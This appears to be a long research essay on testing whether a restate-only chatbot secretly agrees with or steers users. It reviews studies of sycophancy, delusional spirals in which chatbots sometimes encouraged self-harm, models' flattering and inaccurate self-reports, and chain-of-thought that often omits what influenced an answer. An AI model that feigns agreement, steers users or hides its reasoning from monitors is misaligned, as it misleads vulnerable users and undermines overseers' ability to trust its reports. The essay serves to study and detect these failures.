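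If a model opens its reply to nearly everyone in distress with "It's understandable that you feel this way," a user can learn very little about her own case from that sentence. This pattern is consistent with simulated agreement but doesn't prove it, because the study never gave a model the same story from people with opposite views.

The same data suggest that removing advice doesn't remove validation. Advice appeared in 96 per cent of replies from GPT-4 Turbo and 55 per cent of those from its successor, GPT-4o, while validation rose from 90 to 96 per cent. The posts and the labelling method also differed between the two, so the comparison is rough.

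### What earlier conversations change

Most of these tests begin with an empty conversation, but a person who keeps a journal with a model may have months of history. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) had 38 people use a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on conflicts from the same Reddit forum, with and without that history.

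Memory profiles, which condense what a system has learned about a user, had the largest effect on three of the models. With a profile, agreement rose by 45 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 per cent for GPT 4.1 Mini. Llama 4 Scout agreed 25 per cent more often when it had the user's full conversations, and 15 per cent more often even when it had synthetic conversations unrelated to the user. Neither the profiles nor the users' conversations significantly changed how often GPT 5.1 agreed.

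Jain and colleagues also tested whether models slant explanations of political topics towards the user's opinions. Participants rated on a four-point scale how well each explanation matched their own views. The ratings rose by about a quarter to half a point, but only when the model could infer the participant's politics from the history.

A user who states no view now may have revealed one weeks earlier. In the three-user test, the neutral version is neutral only if the model has no memory of the person, so a developer should run the test once with an empty history and again with a realistic one. In the finished product, the model that writes the restatement could see only the latest message, while the checker sees all the user's messages. The restating model would then have less information about the user's personality to use in flattering them. It might sometimes be unable to tell who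 "he" refers to, in which case it can keep the pronoun.

### Summaries in conversations that ended in harm

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) provides the most troubling evidence about restatement. It draws on the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from using a chatbot, some of them reached through a support group. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, and every person's log showed signs of delusional thinking. For example, users believed that they had discovered faster-than-light travel or that the chatbot was conscious.

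Moore and colleagues defined 28 behaviours and had a Gemini model check every message for them. One was the "reflective summary", in which the chatbot sums up what the user has said to signal understanding. It appeared in 36.3 per cent of chatbot messages. They class it as a form of sycophancy, along with affirming the user's views, dismissing evidence against those views, and telling the user that an idea has grand significance. They call the summary the most common of these, but their own figures put grand significance slightly higher, at 37.5 per cent.

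The chatbot often rephrased what the user had said, extrapolated from it, and then told the user how special it was. When one user wrote about whether a machine's inability to feel stillness might rule out sentience, the chatbot called this "a huge potential angle in both AI research and philosophy". A reflective rule would allow the rephrasing but not the extrapolation or the praise, and a checker that compared each claim with the user's words could catch both. This pattern is a reason to be wary of summaries that come with either, and to want a strict rule.

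The study can't show whether the summaries did any harm by themselves, because it didn't test cause and effect or compare its participants with people who used chatbots without trouble. Summaries may be just as common in ordinary conversations, since Gueorguieva and colleagues found paraphrase in almost every supportive reply by a model. Moore's participants were volunteers, and some exchanged tens of thousands of messages, so a few heavy users may dominate the percentages. About 81 per cent of the chats were with GPT-4o, and too few were with GPT-5 to compare the two.

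The labels are also uncertain. On a sample of 560 messages, agreement corrected for chance was 0.613 among the human raters and 0.566 between the Gemini model and the human majority. These are averages, and agreement on some behaviours was much lower.

The logs also illustrate why the role needs an exception for danger. In 69 messages, users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbots acknowledged the users' pain in about 66 per cent of these cases, but discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in only 56 per cent. In about 10 per cent, they encouraged or assisted self-harm.

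### Preference training and newer models

Real preference data show a slight preference for agreement, which training can turn into a strong tendency. According to a summary by Celebi and colleagues, Sharma and colleagues studied about 15,000 comparisons between pairs of replies and found that matching the user's beliefs raised a reply's chance of winning by about 6 per cent. If that means a rise from 50 to 56 per cent, idealised preference training with the penalty β at 0.1 would multiply the odds of the agreeing reply by about eleven. Cheng and colleagues found that preference datasets also reward the face-saving behaviours that ELEPHANT measures.

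Developers have made progress in reducing the cruder forms of simulated agreement. Celebi and colleagues asked 22 models 1,302 multiple-choice questions, once neutrally and once with a false claim from a supposed expert. GPT-4 adopted the false answer in 80 per cent of cases and GPT-5 in 4 per cent.

More recent models also seem to hold their ground in moral quarrels. Isley and colleagues gave models conflicts from Reddit twice, once in the poster's own words and once as a neutral account of the same events by a third person. Let a be the share of cases in which the model blames the poster more in the neutral account, and b the share in which it blames the poster less. Their score then works out as

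1/2 + (a − b)/2,

so 0.5 means that telling the story oneself brings no advantage on balance. GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 0.47 and 0.50. Llama 4 Scout scored 0.56, which means that a was 12 percentage points larger than b.

The score can hide how often a model changes its verdict. If a and b were both 0.3, a model would score a perfect 0.5 even though its verdict changed in 60 per cent of cases. Isley and colleagues also caution that they tested only one signal, the user's position in the conflict, and don't claim that these models are independent in general.

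A model that judges independently may still not restate plainly. GPT-5.6 Terra kept its judgement steady but was also the most receptive of the three, meaning its replies were full of acknowledgement, hedging and common ground. A model like that may no longer tell the man he was right about the birthday party, but it could easily begin with "I can see why you said no", which someone who wants only reflection would still have to ban.

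### Banning the wording

The simplest remedy is to forbid phrases that express agreement. *Breaking the Illusion of Identity in LLM Tooling* (Miller, 2026) presents seven rules for making a model sound like a tool. They ban the first person, emotion, hedging, stated preferences, references to earlier remarks, chatty phrasing, and pleasantries or judgements on the user's input. Miller tested them on Claude Sonnet 4 in 780 short conversations covering 30 software tasks. Half the conversations used the rules as the system prompt, and the other half had no system prompt. With the rules, the count of phrases on Miller's list of human-sounding markers was 33, compared with 1,233 without them.

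About three fifths of the drop came from words like "I" and "we", which have little to do with agreement. Emotional words and social formulas, which are more relevant, fell from 197 to zero. That is encouraging, but nobody in the experiment was upset or hoping for support, and the conversations were only two turns long. The replies were also about half as long as before, and Miller did not check whether they had lost anything useful.

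Some of the rules would make a restatement less accurate. One bans phrases such as "not sure if", because they make the program sound like someone with doubts. If a user writes "I'm not sure if I was right", an accurate restatement needs that phrase, and a model that avoids it may present her doubt as a conclusion. A version of these rules for a reflective model has to exempt anything the user said herself. It should keep the bans on praise, sympathy and words like "exactly", and the three-user test can then catch agreement expressed in plainer language.

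A developer with access to a model's internal activations could try to suppress agreement by editing them. But when Buchan did this, the model also became less willing to affirm facts like the Earth being round.

### Showing attention without agreeing

Restatements without warmth may put people off. Isley and colleagues argue that much of what researchers count as sycophancy is good manners. Psychologists use the term "conversational receptiveness" for language that shows a willingness to engage with an opposing view. A receptive speaker may say "I can understand why you like the poem" and then explain what is wrong with it. Tests of social sycophancy treat some of the same language as sycophantic.

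To demonstrate the overlap, Isley and colleagues took human comments that told Reddit posters they were in the wrong and had a model rewrite them more receptively. The verdict stayed the same in 97.9 per cent of cases, but the sycophancy scores rose sharply. In an experiment, 200 participants rated such rewrites 1.5 points higher than the original human comments on a seven-point scale. Rewriting comments that models had written, which were already more receptive, raised ratings by only 0.13 points.

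This objection is strong against any benchmark that treats warmth as proof of deference. It has less force against a reflective rule, because the user has asked for neither warmth nor judgement. "I can understand why you said no" breaks the rule even if the model has, in some sense, a harsher verdict that it doesn't state. Tests should report validation and endorsement separately, since a model can produce a lot of one and none of the other.

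Asking for warmth can also bring agreement back. When Isley and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 5 to be more receptive, its score for siding with the poster rose from 0.47 to 0.56, and Gemini 3.7 Flash went from 0.49 to 0.54. The shift nearly disappeared, with scores of 0.48 and 0.50, when the model wrote its answer first and then used a separate tool to soften the tone. A developer who finds bare restatements too cold could likewise have the model write the restatement first and then adjust its tone. The checker would read the result last, in case the new tone had added sympathy.

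A full and accurate restatement may show enough attention. If the model restates the brother, the girlfriend, the birthday and the man's own opinion, he knows that it has processed all four. Whether that satisfies him probably depends on why he wanted a reflective model.

### Whether users hear agreement

*Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) points out that sycophancy means trying to win a person's approval, yet none of the studies it reviews measured how people perceive the replies. It suggests more modest terms for what such studies measure, such as "agreeableness bias". This criticism is mainly about terminology when a study tests for endorsement. If a model tells one man he was right and another he was wrong, when only their opinions differ, it is fitting its agreement to the user whether or not either man notices. The criticism is much more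 serious for tests of silence, because the only concern there is how the user interprets the silence.

Researchers have since begun to ask people more directly. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) describes a questionnaire whose items draw on earlier accounts of sycophancy and on dictionary definitions. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compares an AI that affirms the user's views with a neutral one that neither agrees nor disagrees. But the neutral AI presents several perspectives, which a purely reflective model isn't allowed to do, so the comparison doesn't show how people would perceive a bare restatement.

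A small experiment could test whether users mistake restatement for agreement. The developer would randomly assign users to three groups. In the first, the model restates only the facts. In the second, it also says "You think you were right to ...". The third is the same as the second, but with a printed notice that repeating isn't agreeing. Afterwards each user would answer the question "Does the model think you were right?" with "yes", "no" or "it gave no opinion". If the role works, nearly everyone should choose the last answer. If many people in the third group still say "yes", better wording probably won't solve the problem, and the developer may have to let the model say from time to time that it has given no opinion.

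It would be worth asking users again a month later, after they have reread the conversation. Someone who keeps a journal may notice "you think" on the evening she writes but skim past it when she rereads the entry for reassurance.

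## Testing for steering by selection, emphasis and questions

A reply that adds nothing and expresses no agreement can still steer a conversation by what it repeats. Suppose a woman writes, "I've slept badly since the move. The garden is lovely in the mornings. I miss my old neighbours. My daughter has made two friends." One model replies, "You've slept badly since the move, and you miss your old neighbours." Another replies, "The garden is lovely in the mornings, and your daughter has made two friends." Neither reply adds a claim, and both have an omission rate of one half, so that measure doesn't distinguish them. But if she gets the first kind of reply every evening, she may come to think of the move as a mistake, whereas with the second kind she may stop mentioning her sleep.

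A model that repeats all four statements can still steer by how it arranges them. "The garden is lovely, but you've slept badly" makes the same claims as "You've slept badly, but the garden is lovely", but most English speakers would hear the part after "but" as the main point. A question such as "How have you been sleeping?" has a stronger effect, since the woman has to answer it or visibly avoid it.

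The strict rule prevents most of this steering by requiring the model to restate every statement in order and banning questions. The risk is greatest when the model may shorten what the user says, even if it can only copy her sentences.

### Rogers's own sessions

In 1966 the psychologist Charles Truax published a study of whether Rogers had steered a client. He took excerpts from recordings of Rogers's long and successful therapy with the client. Raters judged the client's statements on nine characteristics, such as how much insight they showed, and judged Rogers's replies for empathy, warmth and directiveness. If Rogers had been wholly nondirective, these qualities in his replies should not have depended on the kind of statement the client made.

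Rogers's responses depended on five of the nine characteristics. He tended to respond more favourably when the client showed insight, drew distinctions between feelings, worked on a problem, spoke less vaguely, or expressed himself in a style like Rogers's. Four of these five became more common as the therapy went on, while three of the other four showed no clear change. Truax concluded that Rogers had been rewarding some kinds of talk, presumably without meaning to.

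The first finding is stronger than the second. Truax studied only one client, with no comparison, and a client whose therapy succeeds will probably show more insight over time whatever the therapist does. Chance could also explain the match between what Rogers favoured and what increased. If five changes fell at random among nine characteristics, at least four would land on the favoured five about one time in six. Truax also measured the manner of Rogers's replies, not which statements he repeated. Still, the study shows that a listener who sincerely tries not to direct can respond unevenly, and that researchers can detect this from transcripts.

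### A direction that builds up

Designers of listening apps must concede a good deal to critics of neutrality. Every reply gives some of the user's words more weight than others, and so does silence. Preference training inclines the underlying model to end replies on a hopeful note. The app is also built on the assumption that examining one's life is worth the time, which not everyone believes.

A designer can accept all of this and still defend the narrower aim of giving the app no target state for the user, such as recovery, growth or resolution, so that the small pushes in individual replies don't add up to a large one. One name for this property is "arc-neutrality", and it is usually compared to a random walk, in which each step has a direction but the walk as a whole favours none. The aim is worth having because an app designed to move users towards improvement puts pressure on people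 who aren't improving. Someone whose grief has lasted three years may read each hopeful closing line as a hint that she should be over it by now.

The narrower claim can also fail in ways a developer can check. It fails if replies repeat the user's words of resolution more often than her words of doubt, or if the app's memory drops painful entries sooner than pleasant ones. It also fails if the memory gives a turning point more weight than a long stretch without change, because the record will then suggest that she changed even if she hasn't. Another failure is that the app describes her with growing confidence merely because it has stored more about her.

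The exception for danger to life doesn't fit this aim, because a model that leaves the role to keep someone alive is acting on a preference about how that person's life goes. The designer can only disclose this. A later owner of the app could use the same reasoning to add more exceptions, so users also need to know who may change the rule.

The comparison with a random walk has a more serious weakness. The steps of a random walk don't affect later steps, but a user who hears a reflection may say more about whatever it repeated, which gives the next reflection more of that subject to choose from. Through this feedback, even an unbiased model can push an individual user steadily in one direction.

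### An urn model

Pólya's urn, a standard puzzle in probability, shows how this could happen. An urn starts with two balls, one for work and one for marriage. We draw a ball at random, and the model reflects that theme. We then put the ball back with another of the same kind, to represent the user saying more about what she has just heard, and repeat the process many times. This illustrates a mechanism but doesn't measure how people or models behave.

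The procedure favours neither theme. After two draws, the chance that both were work is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, the chance that both were marriage is also 1/3, and the chance of one each is the remaining 1/3. The same holds for any number of draws n. A particular sequence with k draws of work has probability k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!, and there are n!/(k!(n − k)!) such sequences, so

P(work drawn k times) = 1/(n + 1) for every k from 0 to n.

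Every split between work and marriage is equally likely. Work's share averages one half, but in a long conversation it is as likely to be near 5 per cent as near 50. Work ends above 75 per cent in a quarter of conversations and marriage does in another quarter, so one theme dominates half of all conversations. Without feedback, 100 draws would nearly always give each theme between 40 and 60 per cent.

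An app could therefore be neutral on average across its users even if many of their conversations are lopsided. Whether that counts as steering depends on what the user wanted. A developer who promised only that the app would have no target state has kept that promise, but a woman whose reflections turned into a year of writing about her marriage may not care that another user's reflections drifted towards work.

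If a constant bias makes each work ball 10 per cent more likely to come up than each marriage ball, the share of work approaches 100 per cent in the long run. This happens very slowly, and after 1,000 reflections the average share is still only about 60 per cent. At that stage, chance early in the conversation has usually affected the share more than the bias has. A user who notices that her conversations always return to her marriage therefore can't tell whether the model has a bias or whether a few early reflections set the subject.

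The urn probably exaggerates the feedback, because people also bring up subjects for their own reasons. If the user picks one of the two themes at random in one turn out of ten, regardless of what the model has reflected, the unbiased urn eventually returns to an even split, though this can take thousands of turns. A developer would have to measure how strongly a reflection affects the next message, for example by randomly assigning half the users to see the first theme in their message reflected and the other half the second, then counting which theme each user writes about next.

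### Selecting among true statements

The most detailed study of selection, *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026), simulated conversations between a chatbot and a user who revises her beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. She starts at even odds on one question, such as whether vaccines are safe. In each round she voices an opinion, picking each side with a probability equal to her current belief in it. The chatbot then receives two pieces of evidence, each of which points to the truth with probability 3/5. It mentions one, and she updates her belief. An impartial chatbot picks the piece at random, while a sycophantic one picks whichever better supports the opinion she has just voiced.

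In one version, the sycophantic chatbot can still mislead her even though it can only choose which facts to mention, not invent them. An impartial chatbot mentions a misleading fact 40 per cent of the time. If she has just voiced the false belief, the sycophantic chatbot can mention a misleading fact whenever at least one of the two available facts is misleading, which happens in 1 − 0.6² = 64 per cent of rounds. If she has voiced the true belief, it mentions a misleading fact only when both are misleading, which happens in 0.4² = 16 per cent of rounds. Suppose the chatbot always flatters her and she doesn't suspect it. Once her confidence in the false belief passes about 71 per cent, more than half the facts she hears are misleading, and on average each round takes her further from the truth. A surplus of twelve misleading facts is enough to raise her confidence in the false belief from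 50 per cent to over 99 per cent.

Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of flattery and counted how many users ever reached 99 per cent confidence in the false belief. The truthful chatbot misled fewer users than one that could invent evidence. But even when only 10 per cent of its replies were flattering, it misled significantly more users than an impartial chatbot did. Warning users that the chatbot might flatter them reduced the effect but didn't remove it. Among warned users, the truthful chatbot misled more people than the inventing one, perhaps because selected facts leave fewer statistical signs of flattery than invented ones.

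This evidence comes from a simulated, idealised reasoner with settings that the researchers chose as plausible, and no people took part. The simulation also differs from a reflective role because its user hears new facts about the world, whereas a reflective model only returns what the user has already said. An ideal reasoner who remembers everything she wrote would learn nothing from hearing part of it again, so a purely reflective chatbot would have no effect on her in this simulation.

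Real users forget what they wrote, though, so a journal app that shows a user six of last year's entries about her marriage gives her something close to new evidence. If the app picks entries that fit her current mood and she takes them for a fair sample, she is in much the same position as the simulated user. The result therefore applies more to apps that bring back old entries than to a model that restates the latest message. It also suggests that a warning about selection would only partly protect users.

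### Leading questions

AI interviewers provide evidence from real conversations, because their developers also want to draw people out without suggesting answers. *InterviewPlayground* (Ivey, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports 15 studies in which five AI interviewers questioned 450 people about weight management, Asian American identity or AI at work. It defines a leading question as one that suggests a desired answer, embeds an assumption or otherwise steers the participant. A Gemini model read the transcripts in ten-turn excerpts and marked each of the interviewer's utterances as leading or not. Human raters identified leading questions fairly consistently, though far from perfectly (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.68), and the model agreed with the typical human rating about as closely (0.70).

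Some leading questions look ordinary in context. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When the Interviewer Is a Bot*, quote a session in which a 2025 GPT-4o voice model asks a student how AI might change jobs in computing. He describes several uses and no drawbacks. The model calls these great examples, adds that AI could speed up learning and improve accuracy, and asks whether there might be a downside. He says there are many and spends his whole reply on them. The model then tells him "you're right". A summary would truthfully report that the student worries about AI at work, although the model brought up the downsides first.

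Order matters when a model asks several questions at once. Of the 230 turns in which the model asked a question, 28.7 per cent contained more than one, even though Zhang and colleagues had instructed it to ask one at a time. Participants often answered only the first, so the first question often determined what they talked about.

A count of leading questions can also miss words that the interviewee borrows from the interviewer. *SparkMe* (Anugraha, Padmakumar and Yang, 2026) compared two AI interviewers in a study of 70 workers and found very few leading or suggestive questions from either. The paper's own interviewer plans ahead by simulating how a conversation might go. In one example, a language model plays the interviewee, a legal professional. The answer that the interviewer simulates for her mentions using AI to "stress-test" assumptions. The interviewer then asks her about AI as a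 "stress test" for her reasoning. She replies that she treats it as "a deliberate stress test", which a reader who saw only her answer would take for her own phrase.

Anugraha and colleagues also asked five experts to rate 20 transcripts for how well they preserved the participant's authorship. The planning interviewer scored 3.75 out of 5 and the simpler one 4.20, though with so few transcripts the difference may be due to chance. The experts rated the planning interviewer higher for probing. A developer who trains or selects a model for good follow-up questions may therefore end up with one that is less suited to a reflective role.

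The number of questions is another influence. In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 41 students to a chat interview with either a person or a small language model. Both interviewers had instructions to avoid leading questions. The interviews lasted about equally long, but the model asked more than twice as many questions. The study didn't count leading questions, but if they made up the same share of each interviewer's questions, the students who talked to the model would have met more than twice as many of them.

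Prompts for AI interviewers show how to write a ban on leading the respondent. *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026) includes a German prompt that gives a wrong and a right way to ask about an immigration law for skilled workers. The wrong one adds that the law is important for the economy, while the right one only asks what the person thinks of it. The prompt also forbids remarks such as "That's an important thought" and allows only neutral replies such as "Thank you". But it tells the model to repeat key points now and then to check its understanding, and lets the model decide which points are key.

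Even if a reflective model may ask only whether its restatement is right, it can still lead the user with a question like "So it's mainly about your husband?" The looser rule should therefore fix the question's wording, for example "Is that right?", and have the program add it after every restatement. If the model decided when to ask, the user could infer that some statements need a second look.

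### Restating what a group thinks

An older experiment shows that a restatement can change opinions even when people consider it fair. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler et al., 2024) describes the Habermas Machine, a system named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Members of a small group wrote their views on a social or political question. The system drafted a statement for the whole group, the members criticised it, and the system revised it. The developers trained the system to maximise the group's approval of its statements.

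Tessler and colleagues report that the study's 5,734 participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Many participants then moved towards a shared position. Groups became less divided after the AI mediation, but not after members only shared their opinions. Majority pressure probably doesn't explain these results, since Tessler and colleagues found that the statements gave prominent space to dissenting voices.

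This experiment doesn't isolate the effect of restatement, because the members also learned about other people's views and helped revise the text, and the system was meant to find common ground. A person alone with a reflective model hears only her own views, but some of these may conflict, and a summary can reconcile them for her in the same way. If she has written "I want to go" and "I can't leave them", the summary "You want to find a way to go without letting them down" would probably please her, but it also turns an open conflict into a plan. If people can rate a statement as unbiased and then change their minds after reading it, a user's impression that the model is neutral is weak evidence that it isn't steering her.

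### The swap test

A developer can measure selection by giving the model messages in which two themes have equal weight. The teacher who is tired of her job might write, "Work has gone badly this week. Things at home have gone well." The developer writes four versions of this message, changing which theme went badly and which comes first, since either could affect the model's choice. The model is allowed to repeat only one of the two statements, because a reply with both would not show which one it favors. A program records which one it repeats.

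The figures in this table are invented.

| First sentence | Second sentence | Replies that repeat the sentence about work |
|---|---|---|
| Work has gone badly | Home has gone well | 80% |
| Home has gone well | Work has gone badly | 60% |
| Work has gone well | Home has gone badly | 50% |
| Home has gone badly | Work has gone well | 30% |

Averaged over the four versions, the model repeats the sentence about work 55 per cent of the time, a slight lean towards work over home. It repeats whichever sentence comes first 60 per cent of the time, and the bad news 65 per cent of the time. A developer who had tried only the first version would have seen 80 per cent and might have concluded that the model strongly favours work, although the order and the bad news account for most of the excess over 50 per cent.

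The preference for bad news is the one most likely to matter to this user, because it could lead her to describe worse and worse weeks, whatever happened in them. The preference for the first sentence seems harmless by comparison, unless she tends to start with complaints.

Forcing a choice reveals the model's preferences, but most people don't use such a model that way. A second version of the test should therefore use longer messages, with perhaps four statements on each theme, and let the model repeat four in total. When a reply mentions both themes, the developer can also record which comes first, which follows "but", and how many words each gets, since a model that always repeats two statements from each theme may still end every reply on the cheerful theme.

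The test needs balanced messages because there is no obvious standard for how often a model should mention each theme in an unbalanced one. If a user writes nine sentences about work and one about her husband, a model that mentions each theme half the time draws attention to her husband. A model that mentions him a tenth of the time matches the proportions of her message, but the single sentence may be what she most wanted someone to hear.

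### How many choices the test needs

Small preferences take many observations to detect. Let p be the share of choices in which the model picks a given theme. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a preference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the developer needs about

n = [1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))]² / (p − 0.5)²

independent choices. For a preference of 55 to 45, this comes to about 780. A preference of 60 to 40 needs about 190, and one of 70 to 30 fewer than 50. The swap test makes good use of each reply, because the same 780 replies, 195 for each version, serve to estimate the preferences for theme, order and mood.

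A single conversation can't reveal a 55 to 45 preference. A user who gets ten reflections an evening would need 78 evenings to collect 780, and even those wouldn't be independent, since each reflection may affect what she writes next. She therefore can't confirm or rule out a slant by rereading her journal, and a developer can't rule one out by reading a few transcripts that seem balanced.

The choices must also come from many different messages. If the developer sends one message about work and home 780 times, the result shows only how the model treats that message, and may be due to a quirk of its wording. With 78 messages, ten replies to each, and a correlation of 0.2 between replies to the same message, the 780 replies carry only as much information as 780/(1 + 9 × 0.2), or about 280, independent replies. Writing more messages helps more than collecting more replies to each. A developer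 who tests twenty pairs of themes should expect about one to look biased by chance, and should repeat the test on any that do.

### Testing whole conversations

The swap test measures the model's preference in a single reply, so it can't show what happens when a user responds to the selection. To test this, a developer can run several hundred long conversations with a simulated user who cares equally about two themes, and record each theme's share of the reflections at the end. The average share shows any bias, while the spread across conversations shows feedback between the model's selections and the user's replies. After 50 reflections, the shares would have a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points if the choices were independent and even, and about 29 points in the urn model. A model could pass the swap test and still produce the wider spread.

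Some evidence supports using simulated users here. Ivey and colleagues repeated their 15 studies with simulated participants, and the numbers of leading questions in the two sets correlated at 0.98. The correlation stayed above 0.9 with each of the seven language models they tried as participants. Simulation can therefore rank interviewers by how much they lead people, though it may not give the same counts.

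In the same comparison, simulated participants tended to say when a question made them uncomfortable, and the interviewer moved on. Human participants more often kept quiet and complained in the survey afterwards. Simulated users may therefore resist an unwelcome subject more openly than real ones, so their conversations may drift less. A developer can allow for this by including simulated users who follow whatever the model last repeated, to approximate a worst case.

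An app with a memory also needs a test for selective recall. The developer can store 100 pleasant and 100 painful entries of similar length and date, use the app for a simulated year, and count how many of each it still brings up. If it has dropped twice as many painful entries as pleasant ones, it is presenting a skewed record of the user's past, even if every entry it shows is accurate.

These tests don't help an individual user during a conversation, but the program can show her what the model left out. Below each shortened reply, it could print the omitted sentences in smaller type, in her own words and original order. The woman who has just read that she sleeps badly and misses her neighbours would then also see what she wrote about the garden and her daughter's two friends, and could decide which of these topics to write about next.

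## What the model's own account, internal measurements and users can confirm

Tests that compare replies with messages need hundreds of replies to give a clear result. Someone with only one conversation will probably look for quicker evidence. She can ask the model whether it only reflected what she said, read the reasoning that some models print before they answer, or rely on her own sense that the ideas were hers. A developer who has the model's weights can also measure what happens inside it.

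### The model's own statement

Suppose the teacher asks at the end of an evening, "Did you only reflect what I said?" and the model answers, "Yes, I only restated your words." The model generated that answer the same way it generated every earlier reply, and it has no separate log of why it wrote them. Preference training also affects the answer, since raters may well prefer reassurance to an admission that the model did more than restate.

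A model can check the claim "I added nothing" against the conversation, which is still in its input. It can compare its replies with the user's messages, as a model judge would, and may find a suggestion it made an hour earlier. Its claim is therefore some evidence, though another model with the same transcript could make the same check. The transcript is much less help with "I'd have said the same whatever you thought" or "I didn't favour any subject", because those claims depend on what the model would have written in conversations that never took place. To assess them, the model would need accurate information about its own tendencies.

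In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested how well nine models could predict their own behaviour in nine sets of tests. They ran three of the models both with and without extended reasoning. In the sycophancy tests, a user pushed back against a correct answer, and they recorded how often the model abandoned it in each academic subject. They then asked each model to predict its own rates and correlated the predictions with the measured rates. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rose and fell exactly in line, and 0 would mean that the predictions were no guide to the behaviour.

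When the models had only a description of the situation, their predictions of their own behavior had an average correlation of 0.04 with what they did across all the tests. The correlation rose to 0.24 when they could read the exact questions. Their predictions of what "capable AI agents in general" would do were about as accurate, at 0.28, and the average of other models' predictions about themselves was more accurate, at 0.35. A model that describes itself seems mostly to be describing AI assistants in general.

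The models' self-descriptions were also flattering. On a scale from 0 to 1, models predicted rates of harmful behaviour about 0.15 lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Almost all denied being sycophantic. One Llama model predicted that it would never give way in any subject, but its measured rate of doing so varied by subject. The newest models in the study, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, were not detectably more accurate about themselves than smaller ones, although the data can't rule out a small improvement.

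Other research on model introspection gives mixed results. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026) lists some studies in which models predicted their own behaviour better than outside models did, and others that found their self-reports unreliable. Special training may explain some of the positive findings. In *Looking Inward* (2024), most models without such training made predictions about themselves that matched their own behaviour no better than they matched another model's behaviour. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) notes that one earlier study found strong signs of introspection only after fine-tuning.

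When Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour, the models learned to make some narrow predictions about it. But the training also changed that behaviour, so each model was partly describing how it had behaved before. Showing a model its record without training it raised the correlation to 0.19, but a separate Claude model that read the same record reached 0.28. This is a reason to ask a different model for an opinion on a transcript.

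A developer can test the model's own account by planting additions in some transcripts, asking the model whether it added anything, and counting how many it finds. The developer can also end two copies of the same transcript with different questions: "You only reflected, didn't you?" and "You slipped in some ideas of your own, didn't you?" If the model says yes to both, its answer follows the wording of the question, much as Model C's verdicts followed the user in the three-user test. An admission is more useful than a denial because it usually points to a particular sentence, which the user can check.

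### Visible reasoning

Many current models generate reasoning, or a chain of thought, before they reply. If the man who kept his brother's girlfriend away from the birthday party read "He wants to hear that he was right, so I'll say so" there, that single conversation would give him good evidence that the model was feigning agreement. If he found no such line, how much that should reassure him would depend on how often models leave out what influenced their replies.

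Researchers usually study this by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint that favours a wrong answer. When the model switches to that answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known study of this kind. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that, in that study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25 per cent of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent.

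Both models are old, and the rates depend heavily on the method. Young ran a similar test on 12 models with publicly available weights and found acknowledgement rates from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent in this test, but Young's hints were more explicit, the judge applied a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the model may have changed since the earlier study.

The hint closest to a user's opinion was that a Stanford professor believed a certain answer. Models that switched to that answer acknowledged the professor's influence in 53.9 per cent of cases by one method and 97.3 per cent by another. The lower figure comes from a Claude model that judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The higher figure comes from a search that accepted any phrase such as "the professor said", with a panel of model judges assessing only the remaining cases. A response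 that said "The professor says B, but I'll work it out myself" and then gave a weak argument for B would pass the phrase search but might not pass the Claude judge.

Even at 53.9 per cent, finding nothing in the reasoning is only modest reassurance. Suppose a model bends towards the user's opinion in 10 per cent of its replies, and its reasoning reveals this in 54 per cent of those cases and never raises a false alarm. If a user reads the reasoning and finds nothing, the chance that the reply bent towards her falls from 10 per cent to

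(0.10 × 0.46) / (0.10 × 0.46 + 0.90) ≈ 0.05.

At the 25 per cent reported for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it would fall only to about 8 per cent. A line that mentions her wish for approval is much stronger evidence than the absence of one.

Models were least likely to acknowledge a hint that they had already given a certain answer in an earlier conversation, doing so in 35.5 per cent of cases. In a long journal, a suggestion the model made in March could therefore influence what it writes in April without appearing in its reasoning. In a rough keyword count, Young found a mention of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning passages but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. A user who asks the model to explain itself in its reply may therefore miss an influence that appears in its reasoning.

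*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports unfaithful reasoning even on ordinary benchmark questions without planted hints, although models trained to reason at length showed less of it than others. Young also cites Baker and colleagues' argument that reasoning can be useful for monitoring even if it is incomplete, as long as it correlates with the behaviour that matters. That supports using a program to search the reasoning for lines about pleasing or redirecting the user, but it doesn't justify releasing a reply merely because the search finds nothing.

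Restating a short message takes little reasoning, so there may be no written reasoning to search. A model can pick the sentence about the teacher's husband without first writing down why. Visible reasoning will therefore probably reveal less about how a model chooses what to restate than about a deliberate compliment.

### Directions inside the model

As a model processes text, it represents each piece of text at each layer as a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can look for a pattern in these numbers that goes with a behaviour. In the simplest method, they collect replies that show the behaviour and replies that don't, record the activations at the same layer for each, average each group, and subtract one average from the other:

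w = (average activation with the behaviour) − (average activation without it).

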